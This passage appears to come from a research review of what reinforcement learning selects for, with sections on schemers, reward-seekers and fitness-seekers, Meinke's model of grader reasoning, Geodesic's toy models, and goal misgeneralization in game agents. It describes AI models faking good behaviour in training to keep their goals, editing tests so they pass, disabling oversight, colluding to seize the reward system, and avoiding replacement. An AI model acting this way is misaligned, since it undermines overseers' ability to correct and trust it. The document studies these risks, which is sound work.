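The schemer's case is less obvious, but a small example from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates it. An agent in a grid gets reward for going to corner A but wants corner B to be reached as often as possible. It knows it will run for two episodes in training and then three in deployment. If it goes to B in training, an update will replace its goal with A, so B will be reached only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, no update will change its goal, and it can go to B in all three deployment episodes. So in training it does exactly what a reward-seeker would do. This strategy depends on the agent having a goal that extends beyond the current episode,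 knowing which behavior training rewards, and expecting the threat of modification to end.

Schemers, reward-seekers and kludges would all exploit a faulty test in training, so seeing a model do it doesn't reveal which kind it is. The difference matters in deployment, where a schemer might try to disable oversight and a capable reward-seeker might find new ways to control its score. A kludge that learned to hardcode answers is less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently, because it has no general aim that would lead it to one.

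### What decides between them

When several motivations produce the same rewarded behaviour, reward can't determine which one develops. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 follow-up to the model, calls the other properties that make one motivation more likely than another "implicit priors".

One such property is simplicity. A fitness-seeker or a schemer has a single goal that applies to all tasks, so every task can strengthen it, while training reinforces each part of a kludge only on tasks of its own kind. Turner raised the same consideration when discussing training on both mazes and sonnets.

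Computation that goes unused in training is a disadvantage for schemers. A schemer has to remember that it seeks reward only to serve a long-term goal, and that it should stop if seeking reward is no longer the best strategy. If this reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, nothing reinforces it. Redwood Research suggests that the reasoning might then atrophy, leaving a fitness-seeker.

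Carlsmith considers an argument that training favours schemers: if performing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide range of long-term goals would motivate a model to do it, whereas the other goals that lead to good performance are much more specific. Training might therefore arrive at a schemer's goal by accident or find a particularly simple one. But he guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning that scheming requires substantially outweighs any benefit from simplicity. He also warns that counting goals can mislead, because it neglects how strongly training selects among them. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if standard training on diverse, long tasks produces a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

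Speed may favour kludges because they don't have to reason about reward each time they act. A child who dislikes pain can avoid injury without calculating its effect on reproduction, and a model that has learned to write clear code can do so without working out that its grader likes clear code. Redwood Research argues that one kind of fitness-seeker can also cache most of this reasoning, and only needs to generalize as if it wanted the outcome. But on familiar tasks, a fitness-seeker that has cached nearly all its reasoning is hard to distinguish from a kludge. They would differ in new situations, where the fitness-seeker could still work out what earns reward.

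The outcome also depends on what the policy tried during training and in what order. Reasoning about the grader may never appear in the samples, or it may appear only after a kludge already gets nearly all the available reward, leaving little to gain. Carlsmith describes a case in which a model acquires a long-term goal before it understands its training, and only later realizes that high reward would serve that goal. Until then, training penalizes the goal whenever it reduces the model's reward.

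This argument assumes that training gets close to the best-rewarded behaviour. Redwood Research admits it is hard to know how close to optimal the final motivations will be, and Turner told Christiano that many complications make it harder for gradient descent to find a global optimum. If training stops well short of one, a policy that does what its users intended and loses a little reward to faulty graders could survive. Developers can also change which motivations earn the most reward. With *inoculation prompting*, for example, the training prompt permits or asks for the unintended behaviour, so a model can produce it while still following instructions.

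### From reward-seekers to fitness-seekers

On this account, reward-seeking is plausible because reward is a simple goal and an AI can pursue it without reasoning about a further purpose. Redwood Research argues that several goals near reward in the causal graph share both advantages, so anyone who takes reward-seekers seriously should take other fitness-seekers seriously too. Its main examples of fitness-seekers are an AI that wants reward on the current episode, one that wants high return on each action, and one that wants to influence the deployed AI whether or not this earns reward.

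The return on an action counts only the rewards that follow it. When a language model gets a single reward at the end of an episode, every action in it has the same return. An AI that wants reward on the episode then behaves just like one that wants return on the action.

The two can differ if engineers also score individual actions. Suppose a coding agent can either fix a program honestly, with a 60% chance of passing the tests, or edit the tests so that they are certain to pass. Passing gives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode. An overseer also adds a score to each action's return, 0 for the honest fix and −1 for editing the tests.

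| Action | Expected reward on the episode | Expected return on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the program honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Edit the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |

The AI that wants reward on the episode edits the tests, while the AI that wants return on the action fixes the program. Redwood Research thinks the second kind might be safer, because it is nearly impossible to seize control of anything with one action, and an instance choosing a single action has much less room to plan and carry out collusion with the instances choosing other actions. Redwood doesn't find this very reassuring, though, because if some instances did gain control of the reward system, they could reward the others for helping at almost no loss to themselves.

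An AI that seeks influence in deployment differs more sharply from a reward-seeker, because it will give up reward to avoid being replaced. Redwood Research illustrates the difference with an *honest test*, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker that believed them should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew the developers would then not deploy it. An influence-seeker would decline the offer and keep behaving well. The test may fail in practice, because a reward-seeker might suspect the developers will interrupt it and train against what it did.

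Features of the training algorithm can also favour influence-seekers. With PPO's clipping, for example, increasing the return beyond some point adds no further reinforcement. Training will therefore favour a pattern that aims directly at being reinforced over one that takes risks for an enormous return. But clipping might instead produce a pattern that pursues return only up to a limit.

Developers who find a reward-seeker with such tests will probably keep training until the tests no longer detect one. Redwood Research expects this to favour whatever misaligned motivations are hardest to notice, such as those of influence-seekers or schemers, or of reward-seekers that have learned not to believe the tests. So finding that a policy doesn't pursue its reward isn't always good news, because the policy may be pursuing something slightly further along the causal chain than reward.

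Real motivations are unlikely to be as pure as any of these. Redwood Research describes one mixed case, an AI that sees itself as a helpful assistant but whose training has led it to mistake whatever earns reward for what the user wants. It would mostly behave like a reward-seeker, though it might behave better if someone convinced it that the user didn't want what the grader was rewarding.

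## A model of when reasoning about the grader spreads

A language model that thinks about its grader may earn a little more reward than one that just does the task. But if it rarely thinks about the grader at first, training might improve its ordinary work so quickly that the advantage disappears before the habit has spread. Meinke's *Physics of RL* uses a small mathematical version of the behavioural selection model to work out which happens first. He hypothesises that more varied training makes reasoning about the grader more likely to spread.

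Meinke sorts every attempt at a task into one of two groups. With probability p, the policy reasons about wanting reward, as an end or as a means, and acts on that reasoning. These attempts succeed with probability s. The remaining attempts succeed with probability l. In one *environment*, meaning one kind of task together with its grader, the expected reward is therefore

J = p·s + (1 − p)·l

The difference s − l is the *skill gap*. It is positive if, for example, a coding model passes more tests when it works out what the tests check than when it simply writes the program. Meinke assumes that s and l can both reach 100% with enough training, so the policy never needs to think about the grader to get full reward.

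### One environment

All three probabilities are sigmoids of trainable numbers: p = sigmoid(z), s = sigmoid(x) and l = sigmoid(y). The slope of a sigmoid is its value times one minus its value, so gradient ascent on J changes the three numbers at these rates:

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(s − l)

dx/dt = p · s(1 − s)

dy/dt = (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

These equations, and the numbers calculated from them below, are a reconstruction from Meinke's description, and his own equations may differ in detail. In the first equation, reasoning about the grader becomes more common whenever it succeeds more often than ordinary work, but it spreads slowly while it is rare. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy practises it.

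Suppose p = 0.01, s = 0.6 and l = 0.4, with equal learning rates. The slopes are 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.002 for z, 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.0024 for x and 0.99 × 0.24 ≈ 0.238 for y. Ordinary skill improves about 99 times as fast as grader-directed skill because it gets 99 times as much practice. By the time ordinary skill catches up, p has risen only from 1% to about 1.003%. From then on, ordinary attempts succeed more often, and training makes grader reasoning rarer.

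Grader reasoning can still win in a single environment if ordinary skill is slow to learn. Meinke calls the factor that scales how fast a skill improves with practice its *learnability*. Grader reasoning can win even when both skills start out equal, if the skill it relies on is learnable enough. But with p at 1%, that skill would need about 99 times the learnability of ordinary skill just to improve as fast.

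It isn't obvious which skill should be easier to learn. One commenter on the post suggested that thinking explicitly about reward might help a model discover effective strategies and reuse them elsewhere, but also thought it quite plausible that task-specific motives would make the best strategies easier to notice.

### Many environments

*Transfer* is the extent to which learning in one environment changes behaviour in another. Suppose the policy trains on 100 environments, all with the same starting values as before. Suppose also that grader reasoning and the skill of using it transfer fully, but ordinary skill does not transfer. Training in every environment then changes the same z and the same x, so the slope of z rises to about 0.20 and the slope of x to about 0.24. Each environment has its own y, whose slope stays at 0.24. Grader-directed skill therefore improves as fast as ordinary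 skill, and the gap remains while p grows. Grader reasoning comes to occur in more than half of all attempts before ordinary skill reaches 70%.

The result depends on what transfers, as the table shows.

| Training | Slope of z (propensity) | Slope of x (grader-directed skill) | Slope of y (ordinary skill) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 environment | 0.002 | 0.0024 | 0.24 | Ordinary skill wins |
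| 100, only grader reasoning transfers | 0.20 | 0.0024 | 0.24 | p rises to about 1.5%, then falls |
| 100, grader reasoning and its skill transfer | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Grader reasoning wins |
| 100, everything transfers fully | 0.20 | 0.24 | 24 | Ordinary skill wins |

When everything transfers fully, all three slopes are 100 times as large as in a single environment. The policy follows the same path 100 times as fast and ends up in the same place. So in this model, variety favours grader reasoning only if grader reasoning and the skill of using it transfer better than ordinary skill does.

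Meinke defines *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments at which grader reasoning wins. He plots it against the model's starting propensity to reason about the grader, for a case with a positive skill gap, where grader reasoning transfers well and ordinary skill hardly transfers. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie on a nearly straight line, and critical diversity rises as the starting propensity falls.

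The equations suggest why the line is straight. When only grader reasoning and its skill transfer, and the propensity p is small, the number of environments N matters only through the product N × p. A propensity one tenth as large therefore requires ten times as many environments. With s = 0.6 and l = 0.4, the critical diversity is a little over 50 environments for a propensity of 1%, and a little over 500 for 0.1%.

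These calculations treat all environments as identical. In other simulations, Meinke placed up to 10,000 environments at random points in an abstract space, with more transfer between closer ones, and varied their starting propensities, skills and learnabilities. He still assumed that grader reasoning helps on average and transfers no worse than ordinary skill. He again found nearly straight lines, with similar slopes for three ways of scattering the points. But he rescaled the distances to make the critical diversities match at one starting propensity, so the simulations don't predict how many environments a real training run would need.

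### Assumptions that could change the winner

Meinke assumes that getting better at ordinary work doesn't improve grader-directed work, which he calls probably quite unrealistic. A coding model needs to know how to program for both. In a footnote, he suggests a variant in which ordinary skill also makes grader reasoning more successful, but not the reverse, and says this would make grader reasoning easier to reach.

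The difference could be large. If shared learning kept the skill gap at 0.2 permanently, grader reasoning would eventually become more common than ordinary attempts, even in the single environment. Reaching half of all attempts would take about 160 times as long as ordinary skill took to close the gap in the first example. But practice at satisfying an accurate grader may also teach the model to do the task well without thinking about the grader, which would help close the gap.

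*Physics of RL* leaves out speed penalties, such as a deduction for long chains of thought. Suppose thinking about the grader lowers the reward for an attempt by 0.05. Once attempts with and without this thinking always succeed, those without it earn 0.05 more, and training pushes p down.

A commenter who wanted the model to include the resources each skill requires pointed out that this could also favor grader reasoning. If one general skill can replace hundreds of local ones, it may reach the same performance with fewer resources. But if reasoning about the grader only works on top of local skill, developing the local skill further might be more effective. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) makes the related point that, when data is limited, a Bayesian analysis can favor a simpler policy that earns less reward over a more complex optimal one.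 Meinke's equations contain no term for simplicity, although Redwood Research counts it among the implicit priors that could decide the outcome.

The model assumes that each attempt either involves reasoning about the grader or is ordinary, but a real attempt might contain forty lines of ordinary programming and one remark about hidden tests. Putting it in either category loses information that could affect what training reinforces. The ordinary category also includes habitual hardcoding, so training that favors ordinary attempts could still produce a policy that cheats.

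Nothing in the model's equations is specific to graders. Meinke says that much of his discussion applies equally to other patterns that help on enough of the training tasks, such as seeking power as a means to something else. A commenter gave the example of arithmetic, which probably transfers very well and has nothing to do with reward. Meinke's hypothesis requires ordinary skills to transfer poorly, but the abilities developers most want from varied training are those that transfer. If careful reading and debugging carry over to new tasks as well as thinking about tests does, adding environments helps both ordinary skills and reasoning about the grader.

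The equations use average updates, so they give grader reasoning a small upward push however rare it is, whereas real training reinforces only what the policy tries. If the reasoning appears once in a million attempts and a run samples 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes an extreme case in which the engineers chose a task that the starting model never got right, and 156 training steps produced no gradient.

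### When the starting point decides

In Meinke's model, starting propensity matters partly because rare behaviour gets little practice. Geodesic, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, UK, has built toy models in which the starting point matters even though no skill improves. The policy chooses among three actions with fixed rewards. Each action has a number that sets its probability relative to the others, and that number changes in proportion to

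(the action's probability) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose two actions each give a reward of 1 and a third gives 0. The two rewarded actions always have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update. If their probabilities start at 20% and 10%, this rule raises them to about 75% and 15% by the time the policy succeeds on 90% of attempts. At 99% success, they are about 92% and 6%. Geodesic proves that the ratio between the probabilities of two such actions keeps growing for as long as training continues, and calls the effect "rich-get-richer".

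If the two actions start out exactly equal, the averaged equations keep them equal, but training on small samples doesn't. In Geodesic's simulations, whichever good action the policy happened to sample more in the first few steps often came to dominate, so identical starting points led to very different policies. Larger batches and lower learning rates made the results more consistent, because each update was closer to the average.

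The two good actions could also stand for two motives that lead to the same behaviour in training. Geodesic simulates a policy that mixes ineffective, aligned and misaligned patterns of thought. The aligned and misaligned patterns complete the training task equally often, but the misaligned pattern mostly fails off distribution. Runs that began with different shares of these two patterns had identical success curves throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well off distribution.

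This extends Meinke's account, in which reasoning about the grader spreads only if it has a higher success rate at some point. Here, the misaligned pattern can crowd out the aligned one without earning more reward, if it starts out more common. The same effect helps developers if the intended motive is more common before reinforcement learning begins.

The starting point gives weaker protection when the rewards differ. In another simulation, a policy can attempt a task faithfully for an average reward of 0.8 or use a hack that always gives 1. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns the faithful solution first, but further training eventually shifts it to the hack because the hack earns more. Under the same rule with only those two actions, a hack that starts at 0.1% of attempts takes about nine times as long to reach half of them as one that starts at 1%. With small samples,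 a run that happens to sample the hack early may learn it much sooner.

Geodesic's faithful attempts can never earn more than 0.8, so the hack never loses its advantage. Meinke lets ordinary skill improve to 100%, which can remove the advantage of grader reasoning before it spreads. In a real training run, a low starting propensity for grader reasoning may therefore prevent its spread, but may only postpone it if the grader's errors permanently limit what ordinary work can earn.

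Geodesic says its models don't prove that language models behave this way. They contain only one task, so they don't test the effect of variety, and the details depend on how they convert trainable numbers into probabilities. In a footnote, Geodesic also suggests why a rare honest motive might overtake a more common scheming one. If a scheming motive sometimes leads the model to defect during training, the honest motive produces rewarded actions more reliably, so the updates may strengthen it even if it starts with a much smaller share.

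### Has anyone tested it?

Meinke thinks it would be hopelessly difficult to check his assumptions one at a time in existing training runs, so he proposes small experiments in which researchers set the quantities themselves. They would choose environments where thinking about the grader helps and fine-tune a language model to do it more often. They would then train on each environment separately to see whether the habit spreads faster where the skill gap is larger, and measure how well each skill transfers to environments the model hadn't trained on. Finally, they would train on larger and larger sets of environments to see whether the habit can start weaker and still become dominant. No published experiment appears to have done all this or measured a critical diversity in a language model.

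Several papers have tested parts of this model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows how to control the starting propensity. It compares ordinary models with copies fine-tuned toward or away from a target behaviour, training all of them with reinforcement learning. The targets are an exact string of text and the correct answer to a problem, whose probabilities are easy to measure. Grader reasoning would be harder to measure because it can take many forms.

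Geodesic reports that Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the starting-point effect. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of transcripts so that each model began as a mixture of policies. Reinforcement learning then produced changes similar to those in the toy model of motives. This shows that the dynamics can occur in a language model, but because the researchers built the mixtures themselves, it doesn't show that ordinary pretraining creates suitable conditions for them.

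Evidence about the skill gap comes from training language models to change someone's beliefs. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that the misaligned strategies that reinforcement learning amplified most were among those most strongly associated with a change in belief, after adjusting for the difficulty of the case and the experimental set-up. This section's model predicts that result for a pattern that earns more reward. However, several legitimate strategies, such as logical appeals, were also associated with larger changes in belief, and an association doesn't show that a strategy caused the change.

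EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* offers a rough parallel to the race between skills. The researchers trained models on coding problems with an insecure grader and compared its scores with those from a secure grader. The gap between the two scores grew about five times more slowly than the models learned to earn reward, and no training run within the researchers' budget produced a high rate of hacking. Some of the gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the insecure grader missed, so the rate of deliberate exploitation was even lower. Ordinary learning was faster in these runs, as it is in the single-environment example, but the experiment measured exploits, not reasoning about the grader.

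How much skill reinforcement learning adds is also uncertain. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that, in mathematics, it mostly changes which of the base model's already favoured tokens the model chooses at a few uncertain points. A method that adjusts those choices without reinforcement learning matched or exceeded the results with much less compute. If this holds more widely, ordinary skill may not improve enough to close a large skill gap, and training would mainly choose between kinds of attempt that the model can already make.

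*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploits learned in four deliberately flawed environments sometimes generalized. Testing Meinke's hypothesis requires a more specific comparison of how far reasoning about the grader transfers and how far ordinary skill does. OpenAI found that sensitivity to the grader's preferences grew during a capabilities-focused run, but this doesn't provide that comparison either, because the researchers compared checkpoints from the run and did not vary the number of environments.

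## What game-playing agents pursue outside their training levels

Researchers can train a video game agent on thousands of levels, then move one object and watch where the agent goes. In the new levels, the agent sometimes loses its skill and gets stuck, and sometimes plays as well as before but heads for something that no longer earns reward. The second kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralization*, and it is the most direct evidence of what a policy pursues when its reward and a proxy goal are in different places.

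### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train agents on games adapted from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. The agents saw only the screen. Each trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, so none could succeed by memorising a few routes.

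In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, then placed it randomly in the test levels. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers ran three other tests with the same design.

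| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran to the end |
| Maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with two objects | A yellow line, placed at random | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

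In the game keys and chests, an agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest takes one key to open. Keys were scarce in training, so an agent that collected every key did well. In the test levels, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

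The CoinRun agent was not completely indifferent to the coin. It missed the coin somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated that a policy unable to see it would. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the training, also reports that the agent did slightly better than expected, but gives as a plausible explanation that the agent had simply learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

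Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. The failure was more persistent in the maze agent, which kept using location as a guide until Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over quite a large region around the corner. An agent can therefore keep relying on a proxy even if the proxy is sometimes wrong during training.

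*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a similar case in a game where the agent earns reward by collecting apples and loses it when monsters hit it. Shields protect the agent but earn nothing. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. The short episodes did contain evidence that apples gave reward and shields didn't, but a policy that overvalued shields lost little reward in them. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

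### A habit of running right, or a goal?

The CoinRun agent may not have been pursuing the end of the level. It may have had only a heuristic, such as "jump over whatever is in the way, and otherwise go right", which it followed without choosing actions for their expected outcome. The maze agent is harder to explain this way. A rule about pressing up and right would often fail in an unfamiliar maze, where the route to the corner may begin by leading away from it.

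Neither standard definition settles the matter. For Shah and colleagues, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, and the model need not represent the goal internally. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path is more probable under a policy that aims at some goal or under a "device", which maps each observation to an action. They tested this on paths they constructed in a small grid. Paths that always led to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while paths that mostly wandered had about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so there is no such figure for CoinRun.

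Langosco and colleagues examined the CoinRun agent's critic, which predicts future reward, to learn more about what the agent was following. The critic gave much higher values to scenes at the end of a level than to scenes elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

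The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, even though they shared most of their layers: the critic predicted reward based on the wall, while the policy moved in a particular direction. Of the CoinRun results, this one bears most closely on whether the policy pursues reward, because a policy that chose actions using its own network's estimate of future reward would have stopped at the wall, or turned back after passing through it.

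In both CoinRun and the maze, the proxy and the rewarded object coincided throughout training, so which one the agent pursued depended on what the network learns most easily. The yellow gem is an even clearer case, because nothing in training indicated whether the agent should pursue yellow objects or lines. Calling its choice of the gem a mistake assumes that the designers wanted it to pursue lines.

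### Redirecting a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Turner, who supervised the work, had predicted that training would produce collections of heuristics that activate in different situations. The agent they chose had trained in mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

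Mini and colleagues ran the agent in thousands of new mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it did not ignore cheese. They could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps between them, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby draws the agent toward it. They conclude that the policy pursues several goals depending on context.

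Mini and colleagues then looked for the cheese's location in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally from each image. About halfway through the network, these numbers form 128 grids of 16 × 16, called channels, each laid out roughly like a map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, high values marked the location of the cheese. They changed the values in these channels in several ways.

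In 200 mazes, they replaced the values of the 11 channels with the same channels' values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed 40% of the time when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly by encoding the cheese's position, though they seem to carry some other information too.

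Setting a single activation, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, to a large positive value (+5.5) often made the agent leave the real cheese alone and go toward the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation. The effect was measured as the average probability per step (a geometric mean) that the agent would follow the direct route to a chosen square. Across all the squares of small mazes, this average was 0.647 when one channel was edited and 0.695 when all 11 were. These are per-step probabilities, so 0.647 would give only about a 1% chance of following a ten-step route without a detour.

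Researchers recorded an agent's activations for a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it moved. This made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but adding the difference didn't make it any more likely to. When they made a similar edit for the top right corner, adding the difference strengthened the corner's pull on the agent, but subtracting it didn't weaken the pull.

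The edits gave only partial control. The agent was hard to steer to some places, especially those far from its usual path to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. Still, changing a mark on the agent's internal map can send it through the maze to a new place, which would be unlikely if it had only a list of separate responses to particular scenes.

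### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The maze edits change where an agent goes, but they don't show whether it plans a route. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was trained with a model-free method, but its network had a memory and ran three rounds of computation before each move.

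Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They began by training *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict information from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Probes given the agent's activations did far better than probes given only the board.

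These predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the agent seemed to try an obvious route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later behavior more accurately.

To find out whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 400 levels that each offered a short and a long path. In 200 of them the paths were for walking to the boxes, and in the other 200 they were for pushing one box to its target. The agent normally took the short path. The researchers then edited its activations, adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short path and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long path. For comparison,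 they added patterns from random probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives the success rate for edits to each of the network's three layers.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

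Results with random probes varied a lot from one probe to another, but the trained probes did better on average in every comparison. The agent therefore forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of selected examples. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

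This result supports the first step of the argument that training selects for reward, which is that training on varied problems can produce a policy that looks ahead. It provides little evidence about the second step, because the edited agent changed only its route and still got the boxes onto the targets, and the experiment never separated getting boxes onto targets from getting reward.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

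In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether it is possible to predict which goal an agent will learn when several goals would earn the same reward in training. They trained 298 agents in small mazes, rewarding each for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many then trained on a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

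The agents mostly had consistent preferences among objects that had never earned them reward, although nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two objects' scores predicted how often the agent would choose one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

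Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the particular object mattered too, which may explain why the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. An agent trained on a red cross mainly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly went for red things. Brown and Young link the general preference for shape to the type of network they used, so it may not hold for other types.

The agents also kept goals from their first stage of training after moving to the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises that sum until the agent reliably pursues the object. In the simplest version, all features are equally easy to learn and their values start at 0. For example, training might stop changing these values once the rewarded object has a value of 2.

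| Stage | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After further training on a red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The second stage starts with the red cross already worth 1, because it is red, so only 1 more has to be shared between "red" and "cross". An agent trained on red crosses alone would have given "cross" a value of 1, so the earlier training has halved the value this agent learns for "cross". The second stage doesn't reduce the value of "diamond", so this agent would prefer the red diamond, worth 2.5, to the red cross, worth 2, even though its most recent training rewarded only the cross.

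The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect another. With the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, compared with 77.28% for a version that considered only the last stage of training. The full model's accuracy fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored the runs in which the agent reached neither object. These accuracies are for the agents used to fit the model, but its prediction error was almost as low for held-out agents.

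Early values also last in Turner's argument, but there a capable agent protects them because it foresees how training would change it. In Brown and Young's model, early goals persist without foresight, because updates stop once the agent earns enough reward and nothing has penalised the old goal. The evidence comes from one type of network in one kind of maze, with only one training run for each sequence of objects.

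### Finding the levels where a proxy fails

Langosco and colleagues needed to move the coin in only 2% of levels, but the proportion needed varies by game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied how many training levels separated the proxy from the true goal in three small grid games. With ordinary training, such levels had to make up about 10% of the total for the agent to learn the true goal in a cheese-in-the-corner maze and in a version of keys and chests. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish, about 1% was enough.

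Training may fail to correct a policy if few levels expose its mistake. Suppose the return on each level is between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels put the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible on the other 99% and loses at most 1 on each level in the 1%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this policy.

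Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training policies to minimize *regret*, which is how far a policy's return on a level falls short of the best possible. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. A mouse that always goes to the corner will then keep facing levels where the cheese is somewhere else. Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within some small margin of the minimum, its average return on any mix of levels from the game is within the same margin of the best possible.

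Real adversaries are less thorough, because they have to find the revealing levels and estimate the regret. Even so, all the regret-based methods trained the mouse to go to the cheese when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of levels. The best method, which also made small edits to high-regret levels, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. But it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each level, and such a program is rarely available outside simple games. When the same method had to estimate that return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game.

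The method also needs correct rewards on the rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong there. The adversary calculates regret from reward, so it would also seek out levels where a grading mistake let the policy score higher by not doing the task. Training would then teach the policy to exploit the mistake. *CoinRun* reports a different approach, in which an agent first trained with the coin at the right-hand end, then kept learning on test levels without reward information, and learned to go for the coin.

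### Could these agents have wanted reward?

These experiments support the claim that training builds goal-directed structure, but none of the agents showed any sign of having reward itself as a goal. Several passed up reward that they had the skill to get, which counts against the view that a policy will by default pursue its training reward in new situations.

But an agent with no concept of a grader couldn't have shown that it wanted the grader's approval. Most of these agents saw only the game, and the program that assigns the reward is outside it. They also had no pretraining from which to learn about graders. The levels offered no way to get the reward without collecting the coin or the cheese. The internal map that tracks cheese could equally well be tracking reward, because the two are always in the same place in those mazes.

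Running past the coin also doesn't rule out that the agent wants reward, because an agent that wanted reward and had learned to expect it at the end of the level would run there too. The permeable wall gives better evidence, because the agent ran past the point where its critic predicted the most reward. But this shows only that the policy didn't follow the critic's prediction in one game.

One agent did receive its reward as an input. Shah and colleagues describe a 3D game in which the agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know, earning reward for each correct sphere and losing it for each wrong one. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. In the test, the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner and kept losing reward, even though it could observe each loss.

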